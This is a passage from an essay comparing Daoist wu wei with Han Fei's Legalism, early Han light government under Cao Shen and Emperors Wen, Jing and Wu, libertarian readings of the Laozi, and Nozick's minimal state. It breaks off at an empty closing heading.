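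Chapter 21 is more troubling, particularly on chapter 36 of the *Laozi*, which says that to shrink something one must first stretch it, to weaken it one must first strengthen it, and to take from it one must first give to it. Chapter 36 ends by saying that, just as fish should not leave deep water, nobody should show the state's "sharp tools" to others. In one of the commentary's examples, the king of Yue entered the service of the king of Wu after a defeat and encouraged him to attack Qi. Wu won, overextended itself, and fell to Yue. In another, the duke of Jin sent jade and horses to the small state of Yu when he was planning to attack it. The commentary identifies the sharp tools as reward and punishment, which the ruler hides from his ministers. If they learn that a reward is coming, they will reduce it and pass off what is left as their own kindness.

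The wording of the *Laozi* can support this reading, but it also allows a milder one, in which the opening lines describe how things go in nature: whatever is about to shrink has usually been stretched first, as the moon is full before it wanes. The chapter is then a warning to the powerful that they are due for a fall. The commentator Wang Bi also took the sharp tools in nearly the opposite way from the *Han Feizi*. He thought they worked by following the nature of things, without punishment, and that displaying them meant relying on punishment, which would ruin them.

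But the Chinese in chapter 36 can also mean "if you want to weaken it", and the line about hidden tools is hard to read as purely a lesson about nature. The chapter's absence from the Guodian slips is only weak evidence that it was written later. Readers could also find indirect control elsewhere in the book. In chapter 66, the sage who wants to be above the people must place himself below them in his speech, and in chapters 3 and 65 the ruler keeps the people from knowledge.

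The Legalist reading therefore distorts some parts of the *Laozi* much more than others. It is a possible reading of chapter 36 and a sensible extension of chapter 60. But it contradicts the complaint about laws in the received text of chapter 57 and the doubts about threats of death in chapter 74. The Legalists mainly kept the sage's stillness and concealment and attached them to laws and threats of death, which the *Laozi* presents as the least trustworthy instruments of rule.

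### The ruler who disappears

Pines argues that Han Fei, an unlikely person to limit a king, devised a system that nearly abolishes the king as a person. Han Fei knew that hereditary succession mostly produces mediocre rulers, so the system had to suit them. He reckoned that sages and monstrous tyrants each appear about once in a thousand generations. A state that depends on a sage would therefore be well governed in only one generation out of a thousand, while one that runs on law and the authority of the throne would be badly governed only under a tyrant.

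The ruler should not follow his tastes, show favour, or rely on his own judgement, and he should reward and punish according to fixed standards. In Pines's phrase, he is "omnipotent as an institution but nullified as an individual". The philosopher A. C. Graham had gone further in 1989, remarking that an elementary computer could perform all the functions of Han Fei's ruler. He also wondered whether the ministers really ruled.

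Han Fei's scheme depends on accurate reports of what ministers have done, and the only people who can supply them are other ministers. Pines finds no solution to this problem in the *Han Feizi* and suspects the omission is deliberate. In a few chapters, Han Fei stops denouncing ministers and urges the king to trust "possessors of techniques", meaning experts like himself. He doesn't explain how these men have escaped the selfishness he attributes to everyone else.

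Han Fei may also have exaggerated the danger that ministers posed to rulers. Pines cites a count of only six rulers murdered by ministers in the Warring States period, against well over fifty in the two or three centuries before. Han Fei was perhaps trying to frighten a king into hiring him, but he died in a Qin prison after a rival persuaded the king not to trust him.

Concealing a ruler, even a well-meaning one, also makes it harder for everyone else to see whether that ruler is still in charge. The ministers could be governing through a passive king, and people outside the palace would be unable to tell that the king was no longer in control.

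### Telling the sage from the controller

The Daoist sage and Han Fei's ruler are both quiet, and it is hard to tell them apart by asking whose ends the quietness serves. The sage seems less self-interested, since he takes less grain and claims no credit, whereas Han Fei's ruler holds back in order to stay on the throne. But the *Laozi* also recommends restraint partly because it keeps a ruler secure, and scholars disagree about whom Han Fei's ruler serves. Goldin thinks that "public interest" in the *Han Feizi* means the ruler's self-interest. Hsiao-po Wang and Leo Chang argue that the ruler's power was ultimately meant to benefit the people, and in chapter 14 a good ruler does stop the strong from oppressing the weak. What a ruler professes is therefore weak evidence of his motives. Whether he continued to hold back when doing so weakened him would be better evidence.

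Han Fei wanted laws to be as clear as possible and only the ruler's *techniques* to be secret, mainly from powerful officials who had strong reasons to deceive him. The sage ruler of the *Laozi*, in chapters 3 and 65, keeps things from ordinary people, which is arguably harder to defend. Distinguishing two kinds of concealment may help the sage's case a little. A ruler who conceals what he would like to hear makes it easier for others to be honest, while one who conceals what he is doing to people takes away their chance to object. Han Fei recommends both, since in chapter 30 of the *Han Feizi* he also advises kings to issue confusing edicts and say the opposite of what they mean.

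Punishment is easier to observe. Han Fei's system relies heavily on it, while the *Laozi* mostly tries to do without it. But the absence of punishment is only limited evidence that a ruler is not controlling people. Liu Xiang, a Han dynasty librarian, reported that Shen Buhai wanted rulers to use technique instead of punishing their subordinates. Close enough supervision leaves very little to punish. We also need to know what would happen to someone who refused to go along, and the case of the hat-keeper, who merely helped without permission, is a useful test for any ruler.

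The most practical test is probably whether the arrangement would still work if everyone knew about it. Much of Han Fei's would, because ministers can read that the ruler hides his preferences, as they could once the book circulated, and still not know what those preferences are. His tricks, however, depend on secrecy. Yu would hardly have accepted the jade if it had known about the attack, and a king cannot take credit for his ministers' work once everyone knows that he does so routinely. For the sage-ruler, the answer depends on how he ruled. If he left people alone, they could find out everything about his reign and still say "we did it ourselves", but if he kept them content by controlling what they saw, finding out might end their contentment.

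This test has a serious gap, because a harsh law also works when people know about it. Everybody in Qin could know the penalties, and the system worked because they did. Exposure is therefore reassuring only when people are also free to refuse, so this test must be used with the one about punishment. Even an arrangement that passes both could be wrong for other reasons, and some secret kindnesses that fail the first may be harmless.

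### Is government by data Legalist?

The word "Legalist" can seem to fit states that govern by targets, scores and automatic penalties. Specialists have made comparisons that point this way, including Graham's computer and Goldin's call for bids. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry likens Han Fei's rules for promotion to those of modern armies and universities, and says that people most readily associate the system with present-day China. An AI-assisted state could run xing-ming on a far larger scale than Marquis Zhao's court could, comparing what every office promised with what it delivered. It might also ease the problem that Han Fei never solved, by giving the ruler information that had not passed through his ministers, although somebody would still have to choose the measurements and maintain the system.

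The label "Legalism" has problems, though. It is meant to translate *fa*, which covers standards, models and methods as well as law. No early thinker called himself a member of a school of *fa*. The grouping became a category for library catalogues, and later scholars often used it as an insult. Some twentieth-century writers called these thinkers totalitarian. That is doubtful, according to the encyclopedia entry, because Shang Yang and Han Fei were more interested in suppressing independent intellectuals than in making everyone believe a doctrine. Someone who calls a government database Legalist may be relying on the label's bad reputation without having shown a close resemblance.

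The comparison also confuses controlling officials with controlling the population. Han Fei's xing-ming was for officials; he wrote that the sage orders the officials and not the people. To control the population, he relied on the laws of Shang Yang, the fourth-century reformer of Qin, who gave ranks to successful soldiers and wanted every family to understand how to earn them. A secret score for citizens fits neither scheme, because it would use on ordinary people the concealment that Han Fei reserved for dealing with ministers, when he thought the rules for ordinary people should be plain.

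The word "Legalist" is more informative if it is kept for systems in which the standards bind everyone except the person who sets them. If it applied to every institution that measures performance and acts on the result, it would cover most later Chinese dynasties, including those whose scholars were ashamed to mention Han Fei, and any university with a promotions committee. Han Fei does urge the ruler to follow the law, but the ruler also makes the law, and nobody in the *Han Feizi* has the job of checking whether the ruler's own results match his words.

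## Light government in the early Han dynasty

The Qin dynasty, which governed by methods close to Han Fei's, collapsed in 207 BCE. After several years of civil war, Liu Bang, a former minor official, founded the Han dynasty in 202. The next sixty years or so are as close as any period comes to a trial of wu wei in a large state. The Han court taxed lightly, fought few foreign wars and left most of its laws unchanged, and some of its leading figures defended these policies with ideas from Laozi.

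Historians call the outlook of these people Huang-Lao, after Huangdi, the mythical Yellow Emperor, and Laozi. In *Addressing Fundamental Issues in Huang-Lao Daoism Studies*, Cao Feng (2026) finds quiet non-action and the supremacy of the ruler among the themes that go under this name in Sima Qian's history. Huang Sheng, a Huang-Lao thinker, defended the ruler's supremacy in a debate before Emperor Jing. He argued that the founders of the Shang and Zhou dynasties had done wrong by overthrowing tyrants, since a worn-out hat still belongs on the head and new shoes still belong on the feet. On this view, the ruler ought to do little, but nobody may remove him for doing more than he should.

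### A chancellor who changed nothing

Cao Shen had enforced Qin law in Liu Bang's home district before joining the revolt. Liu Bang later made him chancellor of Qi, a kingdom in the east. According to the Chinese Text Project's biography, Cao first asked Confucian scholars how to govern Qi and was not impressed. He then consulted a Lord Ge, who taught him that if the government values stillness, the people will settle themselves. In 193 BCE Cao succeeded Xiao He, who had drawn up the dynasty's laws, as chancellor of the whole empire.

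Cao Shen kept those laws and spent his days drinking. Frog in Well's *Management by Hard Liquor* (2009) translates a passage in which officials came to complain that he was neglecting his duties. He poured them strong liquor until they left drunk, without having raised the subject. The Historian's Hut's *Cao Shen and the Failed Interventions by Other Officials* (2019) retells more of Sima Qian's stories. When clerks disturbed the neighbourhood with their singing, Cao Shen brought wine and joined them. When his son questioned him at the emperor's request, Cao Shen gave him 200 strokes with a rod. He also filled his office with loyal and generous men who ran the government while he drank, and appointing them was probably the most important thing he did.

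Emperor Hui eventually asked his chancellor, Cao Shen, for an explanation. In Sima Qian's account, Cao Shen got the young emperor to agree that neither of them was the equal of his predecessor, and concluded that they would do best to keep what those men had set up. This argument from modesty gives a mediocre chancellor a reason to leave laws alone only if the laws are good. It doesn't assume that people form an order of their own.

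After Cao Shen died in about 190 BCE, people reportedly sang that Xiao He had made the laws plain, and that Cao Shen had upheld them and "governed with purity and stillness, and the people were at peace." By the standard of chapter 17 of the *Laozi*, Cao Shen belongs to the second-best kind of ruler, the kind people love and praise, because the people knew who he was and what he had refrained from doing.

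The laws in the song were fairly harsh. In the 1980s archaeologists found a collection of Han statutes from about 186 BCE in a tomb at Zhangjiashan, in Hubei. The statutes closely resemble Qin law, with detailed rules for registering households and mutilation among the penalties. Cao Shen's non-action therefore meant running a Qin-style legal system without adding to it.

### What Emperors Wen and Jing did

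Emperor Wen, who reigned from 180 to 157 BCE, went further and removed parts of the system. Sima Qian's annals of Emperor Wen record an argument in 179 BCE over the law that punished a criminal's innocent parents, wife, children and siblings along with him. Wen's officials defended it by saying that the people cannot govern themselves, which contradicts the *Laozi*'s main premise. Wen replied that officials who fail to guide people and then punish them under unjust laws are doing violence to them, and the officials gave way. But in 163 BCE, after discovering that a soothsayer had deceived him, he had the man and his relatives executed.

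In 178 BCE Wen repealed the law against slandering the government, because it kept ministers from speaking frankly and him from hearing about his own faults. The *Laozi* leaves open how a quiet ruler finds out what people think, and the repeal was at least a partial answer. It also departed sharply from Han Fei's advice that a ruler hide his desires, since Wen told everyone what he wanted to hear about.

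Emperor Wen abolished mutilating punishments in 167 BCE after receiving a petition from Tiying, the youngest daughter of Chunyu, a granary official in Qi. Her father was facing mutilation, and she offered to become a government slave in his place. She wrote that a mutilated man could never be whole again, even if he wanted to reform. Wen was moved and blamed crime on his own poor teaching. However, the *Hanshu*, a first-century CE history of the dynasty, records that his officials replaced the loss of the nose or left foot with 300 or 500 strokes, which often killed people, and the loss of the right foot with execution. Emperor Jing, who reigned from 157 to 141 BCE, had to reduce the number of strokes twice.

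People often describe the land tax as falling from one fifteenth of the harvest to one thirtieth. The *Hanshu*'s economic treatise gives a more complicated sequence:

| Date | Tax on the harvest |
|---|---|
| From the founding of the dynasty | One fifteenth |
| 168 BCE | Half of that year's tax remitted |
| 167 BCE | Abolished |
| 155 BCE | Restored at one thirtieth |

So Jing's famous low rate was a new tax after about twelve years without one. Farmers still owed other taxes and labour throughout. Robert Eno, in a passage reproduced in Facts and Details' *Han Dynasty Economy*, lists a poll tax, a land tax and a month of labour each year besides the levy on produce, though he considers the levy the heaviest of the four.

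Wen could afford the remission partly because his adviser Chao Cuo had found another source of grain. From about 168 the court granted noble ranks to people who delivered grain to the frontier. A low rank required 600 *shi* (a *shi* was about 20 litres) and one near the top required 12,000. Chao Cuo reckoned that a family of five harvested at most 100 *shi* a year, so even the low rank required at least six years of such a family's entire crop. The policy shifted some of the burden from poor farmers to rich buyers. It was also designed to make grain more valuable and push people back into farming, so it is hard to describe as non-interference.

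Emperor Wen was frugal. He gave up plans for a terrace when he learned that it would cost as much as ten middling households owned, and he ordered pottery instead of precious metals for his tomb. When he discovered that some ministers had taken bribes, he gave them money from his own treasury to shame them. This resembles the *Laozi*'s picture of a ruler who calms other people's desires by restraining his own. But Sima Qian remarks elsewhere that Wen was fond of *xing-ming*, the Legalist technique of checking officials' results against their words.

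### Would the recovery have come anyway?

At the start of the dynasty, according to Sima Qian's treatise on the economy, the emperor could not find four horses of the same colour for his carriage, and some ministers travelled by ox cart. Grain reached 10,000 coins a *shi*. The *Hanshu* gives the price as 5,000 and adds that people ate one another. About seventy years later, both histories say, granaries were full everywhere and ordinary people kept horses. The strings holding coins together had rotted, so nobody could count the money, and the capital had so much old grain that it spilled outdoors and spoiled.

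Rotting grain is an odd measure of success, because it means the government took in more than it could use. Farmers might have eaten the surplus if the government had left it with them. Population is a better guide. Cao Shen's own estate had 10,630 households when Liu Bang granted it. Sima Qian reports that the largest estates of this kind started with no more than about 10,000 households and that some had 40,000 after a few generations, while the small ones doubled. He explains that people who had fled the wars came home. Their return alone would have produced much of the growth under any government that kept the peace.

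The timing also makes it harder to credit non-action alone for the early Han surpluses. In the 170s BCE, well over a decade after Cao Shen's death, the scholar Jia Yi told Emperor Wen that reserves were pitifully low and that people offered to sell their children after bad harvests. Chao Cuo described farmers selling land and children to pay their debts. Both men were arguing for a policy and may have exaggerated. But if they were roughly right, a generation of light government had not made the countryside secure, and the great surpluses came after Wen had started to promote farming actively.

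Light government probably helped the recovery. Heavy taxes, forced labour and foreign wars would have slowed it, as Emperor Wu later demonstrated. Nobody can say how much of the recovery to credit to light government, because that would require a comparison with an equally ruined region under a more demanding ruler, and the histories give no figures for one.

The historians also had their own reasons for admiring the period. Sima Qian served Emperor Wu, who had him castrated in about 98 BCE for defending a defeated general, so his praise of an earlier emperor who abolished mutilation and avoided wars was also a criticism of Emperor Wu. The sinologist Hans van Ess found that the men whom the early histories call Huang-Lao opposed the northern campaigns and the attempts to weaken the regional kings, and that many had ties to rich families far from the capital. He thinks Sima Qian belonged to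 the same group. Li Rui, whom Cao Feng cites, suspects that most of Sima Qian's Huang-Lao labels reflect Sima Qian's own preferences. Cao Feng thinks the movement was real, because the histories trace a line of teachers and use the name repeatedly. He may well be right, but that would not make the histories neutral about the movement's results.

Sima Qian also described the drawbacks of light government. Immediately after mentioning the overflowing granaries, he writes that the law was lax and that some of the rich took over their neighbours' land and settled local affairs by force.

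### Magnates, kings and raiders

The tax cuts did little for people who farmed someone else's land. Dong Zhongshu, a Confucian adviser to Emperor Wu, complained that tenants under the Qin had paid half their crop to the landlord and that the Han had changed nothing. On the harvest of 100 *shi* that Chao Cuo described, halving the land tax saved a little over 3 *shi*, while the rent took 50. The landowner kept the saving unless he chose to pass it on. Light government left these tenants to deal with high rents on their own.

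The regional kings were a bigger threat to the court. Liu Bang had given large territories to his relatives, and Wen mostly indulged them. Wen also let people mint their own coins, and the king of Wu, who had copper in his mountains, became as rich as the emperor. After the crown prince, the future Emperor Jing, killed the king's son in a quarrel over a board game, the king stopped attending court and claimed to be ill. Wen accepted the excuse and sent him a stool and a walking stick.

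Chao Cuo urged Jing to take land from the kings, arguing that they would rebel either way and that an early revolt would be less dangerous than a late one. When Jing began taking their land in 154 BCE, Wu and six other kingdoms rebelled. Jing executed Chao Cuo to appease them, but this failed, and his generals defeated them within about three months. Afterwards he took away the kings' right to appoint their own ministers.

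Wu had been quiet for decades, and the kings rebelled when the emperor interfered, which supporters of non-interference could cite in their favor. But Wu's king could fight only because two generations of tolerance had left him with an army and a mint. Wen's leniency had not prevented smaller trouble either, since one king rebelled in 177 and the court accused another of plotting in 174. Chao Cuo's prediction cannot be tested, though the speed of the victory suggests that the kingdoms were not yet as dangerous as he feared.

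Restraint was least successful on the northern frontier. The Xiongnu, a confederation of nomadic horsemen, received generous gifts from the Han in return for peace but raided anyway. The *Hanshu*'s annals of Empress Lü, who ruled before Wen, record a raid that carried off more than 2,000 people. In 166 the Xiongnu killed a frontier commander. Wen gathered 1,000 chariots and 100,000 soldiers and wanted to lead them himself, but his mother stopped him. In 158, after a new peace agreement, 60,000 riders invaded two border regions. Wen defended the frontier each time but refused to send armies deep into Xiongnu territory, because he did not want to exhaust his people. That may have been the right decision, given the toll of the later wars, but the people in the border regions suffered for it.

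A similar approach worked better in the south. When the king of Nanyue called himself emperor, Wen honoured the king's brothers instead of attacking him, and the king gave up the title. He had much less to gain from fighting than the Xiongnu had from raiding.

### The *Huainanzi* on the ruler

The *Huainanzi*, written at the end of the period, gives the fullest theory of this kind of government. Liu An, the king of Huainan, gathered scholars at his court to write it and presented it to the young Emperor Wu in 139 BCE. Chapter 9, on the ruler's techniques, opens with a ruler who manages affairs through non-action and teaches without words. He stays still and leaves the work to his subordinates. Cao Feng notes that the chapter adopts a combination of Daoist theory and *xing-ming* already found in the *Han Feizi*.

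The *Huainanzi*'s definition of non-action fits the early Han better than anything in the *Laozi*. According to chapter 9, non-action means that nothing comes from the ruler personally, not that he is frozen and inert. He may use laws, officials and punishments as long as he follows settled standards and not his own wishes. Cao Shen easily meets this definition, even with his drinking, because he refused to change Xiao He's laws. The chapter also gives practical advice, such as working out the year's harvest and the people's reserves before setting taxes.

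Chapter 9 of the *Huainanzi* departs from Han Fei most importantly in its account of law. It says that law comes from human beings, not from heaven or earth. Law arises from what suits people in general, who then use it to correct themselves. Officials restrain the people, the ruler restrains the officials, and law and ritual restrain the ruler, so that he cannot decide matters arbitrarily. He must not do what he forbids the people to do. Han Fei also wanted the ruler to follow fixed standards, but mainly so that ministers could not exploit his moods, whereas the *Huainanzi* treats restraining the ruler as part of the purpose of law.

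Liu An stood to benefit from this conclusion. He ruled one of the kingdoms that a more active emperor would want to weaken, and his father was the king whom Wen's court had accused of plotting. The argument may still be good, but its weakness is that chapter 9 names nobody who could enforce the law against an emperor.

### Emperor Wu's reversal

Emperor Wu came to the throne in 141 BCE, aged about fifteen. His grandmother, Empress Dowager Dou, was a devoted follower of Huang-Lao and restrained him until she died in 135. He then went to war with the Xiongnu and expanded the empire in almost every direction. Sima Qian's treatise records that after the campaigns of 124 and 123, soldiers received more than 200,000 *jin* of gold in rewards, or around 50 tonnes, and over 100,000 Han soldiers and horses had died. It also records that more than 100,000 people worked on fortifying a single new frontier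 region.

Emperor Wu paid for his first wars with his predecessors' savings. When the savings ran out, he sold offices and pardons, taxed merchants' property, and made salt and iron state monopolies. Anyone who made either privately had to wear a fetter on the left foot and lost his equipment. The laws became stricter and more numerous, and Sima Qian describes people worn down by taxes and finding clever ways to evade the rules, much as one would expect from chapter 57 of the *Laozi*.

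Wen and Jing's restraint made it easier for their successor, Wu, to abandon it, because they had left him a full treasury, obedient kingdoms and a working Qin-style administration. Nothing in the system prevented him from doing so. Huang-Lao's defenders had taught that subjects must submit to the ruler, and only Wu's grandmother had managed to slow him down. In 122 BCE his officials accused Liu An of planning a revolt. Liu An killed himself, and the investigation into his plot and those of two other kings led to tens of thousands of executions. Late in life Wu regretted the wars and gave his chancellor the title "Marquis Who Enriches the People".

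## How the liberal minimal state differs from the sage's rule

Emperor Wu could end light government because nobody else had a claim to it. Libertarians, by contrast, think each person has rights against interference, and that the state may do little beyond protecting those rights, if it may exist at all. Several well-known libertarians have nevertheless named Laozi as their earliest predecessor.

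### The claim of kinship

The economist Murray Rothbard called Laozi "the first libertarian intellectual" in a 1990 essay, part of which appears as Mises Daily's *The Ancient Chinese Libertarian Tradition*. His best evidence is chapter 57, where Laozi criticizes prohibitions and describes a ruler who takes no action while the people grow rich. His other evidence is weaker. Rothbard makes the individual's happiness the basic unit of Laozi's politics, an idea that is hard to find in any chapter. He also has Laozi complain of laws "more numerous than the hairs of an ox" and a government "more to be feared than fierce tigers", but neither phrase is in the received text. The phrase about tigers seems to come from a story in the *Book of Rites*, a Confucian classic, where the speaker is Confucius.

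David Boaz of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote more cautiously that the first known libertarian "may have been" Laozi, a sentence that Sinsheimer quotes and defends in a law journal. Long (2003), in *Austro-Libertarian Themes in Early Confucianism*, omits the "may" and says Boaz identified Laozi as the first. Boaz and Rothbard both put Laozi in the sixth century BCE. If the book attributed to him took shape in the fourth or third, Confucius and some of his followers came before it.

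Politicians and economists have quoted the book too. In January 1988, President Ronald Reagan used chapter 60's line about cooking a small fish to warn against too much government, in the last of the speeches collected in *State of the Union Addresses of Ronald Reagan*. Libertarians often report that the economist Friedrich Hayek quoted chapter 57 with approval. Such quotations are evidence that these men liked the lines, but not that anyone got his politics from them. Hayek had reached his argument, about knowledge scattered among many people, through economics.

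Laissez-faire partly resembles wu wei, but on present evidence it is unlikely to owe a debt to the *Laozi* itself. The bolder thesis that wu wei helped to inspire laissez-faire relies on the French economist François Quesnay, who admired China and published a long study of its government in 1767. European readers of his time knew much more about Confucius than about Laozi, and no complete French translation of the *Laozi* appeared until 1842. Quesnay could have met the idea of a motionless ruler in the *Analects*, which had been available in Latin since 1687 and includes the remark about King Shun facing south. The French also had their own story about the slogan, in which a merchant asks Louis XIV's minister Colbert to leave traders alone. Ken McCormick of the University of Northern Iowa, whom Religion & Liberty Online quotes, calls laissez-faire "simply an extension" of wu wei to government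 policy. That is a claim about resemblance, and it could be true even if Quesnay had never heard of wu wei.

### Libertarians and others who disagree

Roderick Long, a libertarian philosopher at Auburn University, thinks his fellow libertarians are wrong to claim the Daoists as forerunners. *The Dao Against the Tyrant* (Rodríguez Carreiro, 2013) quotes his main objection. Long argues that the Daoists distrusted the state largely because they associated it with reason, language, commerce and civilisation, which they also distrusted. In his view, they shared the assumption of those who defended strong government that these things needed central control, but they disliked both the things and the control.

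Long prefers the early Confucians. In *Rituals of Freedom*, a podcast interview with Aaron Powell and Trevor Burrus about his book of the same name, he names Mengzi (Mencius, fourth century BCE), Xunzi (third century BCE) and the historian Sima Qian. Mengzi and Sima Qian noticed that markets bring goods from distant regions without anyone planning it, and Sima Qian praised entrepreneurs for spotting opportunities. Confucians wanted taxes of no more than about a tenth. In a court debate after Emperor Wu's death, they attacked regulations and levies like those he had introduced. When a king asked Mengzi whether subjects could kill their prince, Mengzi answered that he had heard of the execution of a criminal, but not of a prince.

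This is better evidence of sympathy for markets and for resistance than anything in the *Laozi*. But Long concedes that the Confucians were attached to social hierarchy, and he compares their ethics to the virtue theories of Plato and Aristotle rather than to a theory of rights. It is also open to dispute whether Sima Qian, his main source, belongs with the Confucians. If Hans van Ess is right that Sima Qian belonged to the Huang-Lao group, some of the best free-market writing in early China is Daoist.

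Rodríguez Carreiro agrees with Long's conclusion but not entirely with his reason. Libertarianism is a doctrine about when people may use force, so someone can hate commerce and writing and still be a libertarian, as long as he doesn't forcibly stop others from trading or writing. Rodríguez Carreiro objects instead that Laozi's king has to dismantle the institutions of civilisation before he can begin to practise non-action.

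The sage Feldt describes is no more libertarian. In the account that Flavel and Hall quote, he watches over everything to make sure it accords with the dao, and changes policy when it doesn't. A libertarian could hardly accept such an open-ended job for the state. Libertarians would object nearly as much to Flavel and Hall's own maternal overseer, who acts for people's good whether or not they agree.

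Even *Daoism and the Limits of Rule*, an admiring Mises Wire article that otherwise follows Rothbard closely, grants that Daoism has no account of property or self-ownership and no way of settling disputes. Daoism rejects rule because it holds that rule cannot work. *The Laozi and Anarchism* offers an explanation for why the libertarian reading keeps coming back, quoting a remark that the desire to give an ideology an "ancient lineage" is strong enough to overwhelm intellectual caution.

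### Nozick's minimal state

The best-known worked-out theory of the liberal minimal state is in the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). This state protects people from force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. It is also called the night-watchman state, a name that some proposals for superintelligence have borrowed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick took up the project after meeting Murray Rothbard, who thought that even this much government violated rights. Nozick wanted to show that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights.

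Nozick begins with rights, which he treats as limits on what may be done to people. Suppose Anna could stop a murderer from killing three strangers, but only by killing Ben, who is innocent. Nozick holds that she must not kill Ben, even though killing him would mean fewer deaths. A person may accept pain now for a benefit later because both fall within one life. Society has no life of its own in which the strangers' gain could make up for Ben's loss, so killing him would only use him for the sake of others.

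A utilitarian can reply that she never believed in a social being with a life of its own. She thinks it rational to reduce suffering wherever it occurs, and prudence is just the case in which all the suffering occurs in one person's life. Nozick can deny this, but he must also explain why interfering with someone wrongs him. That does not follow from the claim that nobody has a reason to sacrifice himself for the general good. Nozick admitted that *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* contained no precise theory of the basis of rights, and he left open whether they hold in the face of a "catastrophic moral horror".

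Nozick imagines people living without a state. They have a right that others not attack them, but no right that anyone protect them, so they buy protection from competing agencies. Agencies that fight each other are expensive and dangerous to belong to, so the sensible ones agree on boundaries and on courts for settling disputes. Rothbard would accept all of this. The usual economic objection is that safety is hard to sell, because people get most of the benefit of patrols their neighbours pay for. If enough people decline to pay for this reason, the patrols may never start.

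One protection agency or network of agencies then becomes dominant, because having more clients makes disputes cheaper to resolve, which attracts still more clients. Nozick describes the result as a single federal judicial system. His critics Roy Childs and Eric Mack objected that this system might still contain many firms competing on price and on the kind of protection they offer, which would make it a market and not yet a state.

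Nozick's most ingenious step, and probably his weakest, deals with people who do not join the dominant agency. Some of them enforce their own rights by unreliable methods, such as punishing suspected thieves on thin evidence. The agency forbids them to use these methods on its clients, which looks like the suppression of competitors that Rothbard had complained about. Nozick answers that the agency may do this if it compensates those whom the ban leaves worse off, most simply with free or subsidised protection. The agency then controls the use of force and protects nearly everyone, so it has become a minimal state without intending to.

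This answer depends on a weak understanding of rights, on which others may cross your boundaries without your consent if they compensate you. Nozick doesn't allow this for everything. If anyone could break arms and pay afterwards, people would live in fear, even those whose arms were never broken, and the best way to find a fair price is to ask the arm's owner beforehand. But later in the book, when he argues that taking the fruits of someone's labour is wrong, he returns to a strong understanding on which compensation is no excuse. He seems to need each understanding in a different chapter, because the strong one would make it much harder to stop the outsiders and the weak one, as Mack has pointed out, would let the state tax people and repay them in protection.

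Nozick's minimal state oddly resembles a company with directors and clients. It levies no taxes, has no elections or legislature, and doesn't require outsiders to subscribe. Competition would normally keep such a company honest, but a state by definition faces little competition, and Nozick provides no constitution as a substitute. His account also seems to make a state's legitimacy depend on how it began. The encyclopedia entry describes a gang of plunderers who seize power, become sincere libertarians and protect everybody's rights from then on. Condemning their government for its origins alone seems strange. The early Han would face the same difficulty, since it ran an administration that Qin had built by conquest.

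### The framework for utopia

Nozick's last argument for the minimal state is meant to appeal to people who don't share his view of rights. He asks readers to suppose that anyone can create a world by imagining it, and that the inhabitants of each world can leave for worlds they imagine themselves. A world is stable if none of its members can imagine another stable one where they would rather live. People want different things, so there would be many stable worlds and no single best one. In real life, voluntary communities take the place of these worlds, and the minimal state is the framework that lets people found, join and leave them.

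In *The framework for utopia*, Bader finds three arguments for the minimal state in this picture and thinks they all fail. The first is that the minimal state is inspiring because it makes the model real. But people can imagine a new world without giving up anything, while a person who leaves a community may lose her home, her work and her friends. If people stay because they would lose too much by leaving, the stability of their community is no evidence that they think it is the best.

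The second argument is that every utopian could endorse the minimal state. That seems doubtful, because someone whose ideal requires everybody to take part has no reason to accept a framework that lets people refuse. The third is that the minimal state is the best way to get close to utopia. This is partly a prediction about what people will achieve when left to experiment, but a poor community with nothing to trade might do better under a state that gave it some land.

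### Five points of comparison

| | Sage-ruler of the *Laozi* | Nozick's minimal state |
|---|---|---|
| Ground of restraint | Interference causes disorder and makes rule insecure | People have rights that nobody may violate |
| Rules | Few commands and little display of law | Known rules and procedures for settling disputes |
| Limits on the ruler | His own lack of desire, and prudence | Rights, but with no institution to enforce them |
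| What people may want | Simple things, since the ruler calms other desires | Anything they can pursue without violating others' rights |
| Remaining tasks | Seeing that people are fed, calming desires, catching trouble early | Stopping force, theft and fraud, and enforcing contracts |

The first row matters most when interference would work. Suppose a ruler could make a village healthier and calmer by secretly removing one quarrelsome man. The *Laozi* usually advises against such schemes because they go wrong, so a sage who was certain that this one would succeed would need another reason to leave the man alone. For Nozick, the man's rights are reason enough. The sage could still appeal to chapter 27, in which the sage abandons nobody, but that is an ideal for the sage to live up to, not a right the villager could claim against him.

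The two ideals are closer on the third row than libertarians might like. The sage-ruler is limited by his own character, while the limits on Nozick's minimal state depend on the managers of the dominant agency choosing to respect a moral theory. Philosophers who define freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has unchecked power to interfere with you, would object to both. The minimal state still has the advantage that its clients have a fairly definite list of things it must not do to them, so they can tell when it has violated their rights.

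### Where a libertarian must leave the *Laozi*

People who wanted to live like the villagers in chapter 80 could found such a village within Nozick's framework. They could agree to be bound by rules that the minimal state could not impose, and the state would protect them from anyone who tried to modernise them by force.

In D. C. Lau's translation, which Rodríguez Carreiro uses, the chapter's verbs call for action by the ruler, who is to "reduce the size and population of the state" and "bring it about" that the people return to the knotted rope. The sinologist Benjamin Schwartz concluded that the chapter describes a condition that a sage-ruler produces, not one that emerges spontaneously. A defender could answer that the ruler might produce it gently, by no longer rewarding travel and ambition. But a libertarian would still want to know what happens to a villager who buys a boat, which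 the chapter doesn't explain.

Chapter 3 raises a deeper problem. According to one of Bader's notes on Nozick's model, a person who imagines a world may not also determine, directly or indirectly, what its inhabitants will prefer. Otherwise any world could pass the test, because its creator could make everyone in it believe that nothing better was possible. The ruler in chapter 3 does something very similar when he weakens people's wills and keeps them without knowledge or desire. His subjects may well be content, and they may be unable to imagine anywhere they would rather be, but their contentment doesn't count for Nozick's purposes because the ruler helped produce it.

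This objection is strong, but it also raises a problem for the liberal side. Every community shapes what its children want. A child who grows up in one of Nozick's closed communities may know as little about the outside world as the people in chapter 80, and nobody asked for her consent. No real society can follow the model's rule strictly. Liberals can still reasonably ask that people be able to find out about other ways of life and leave, both of which are unlikely in the community chapter 80 describes.

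Nozick's weak version of rights also gives people little basis for objecting to the sage's rule. If rights protect people only from ending up worse off, a ruler who interferes with them and leaves them better off owes them no compensation. Nozick saw that his argument against sacrificing one person for another did not by itself rule out interfering with people for their own good. To reject the sage-ruler's care, a libertarian needs the strong version, which entitles people to make their own choices even when these are bad for them.

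### Where a Daoist must leave the minimal state

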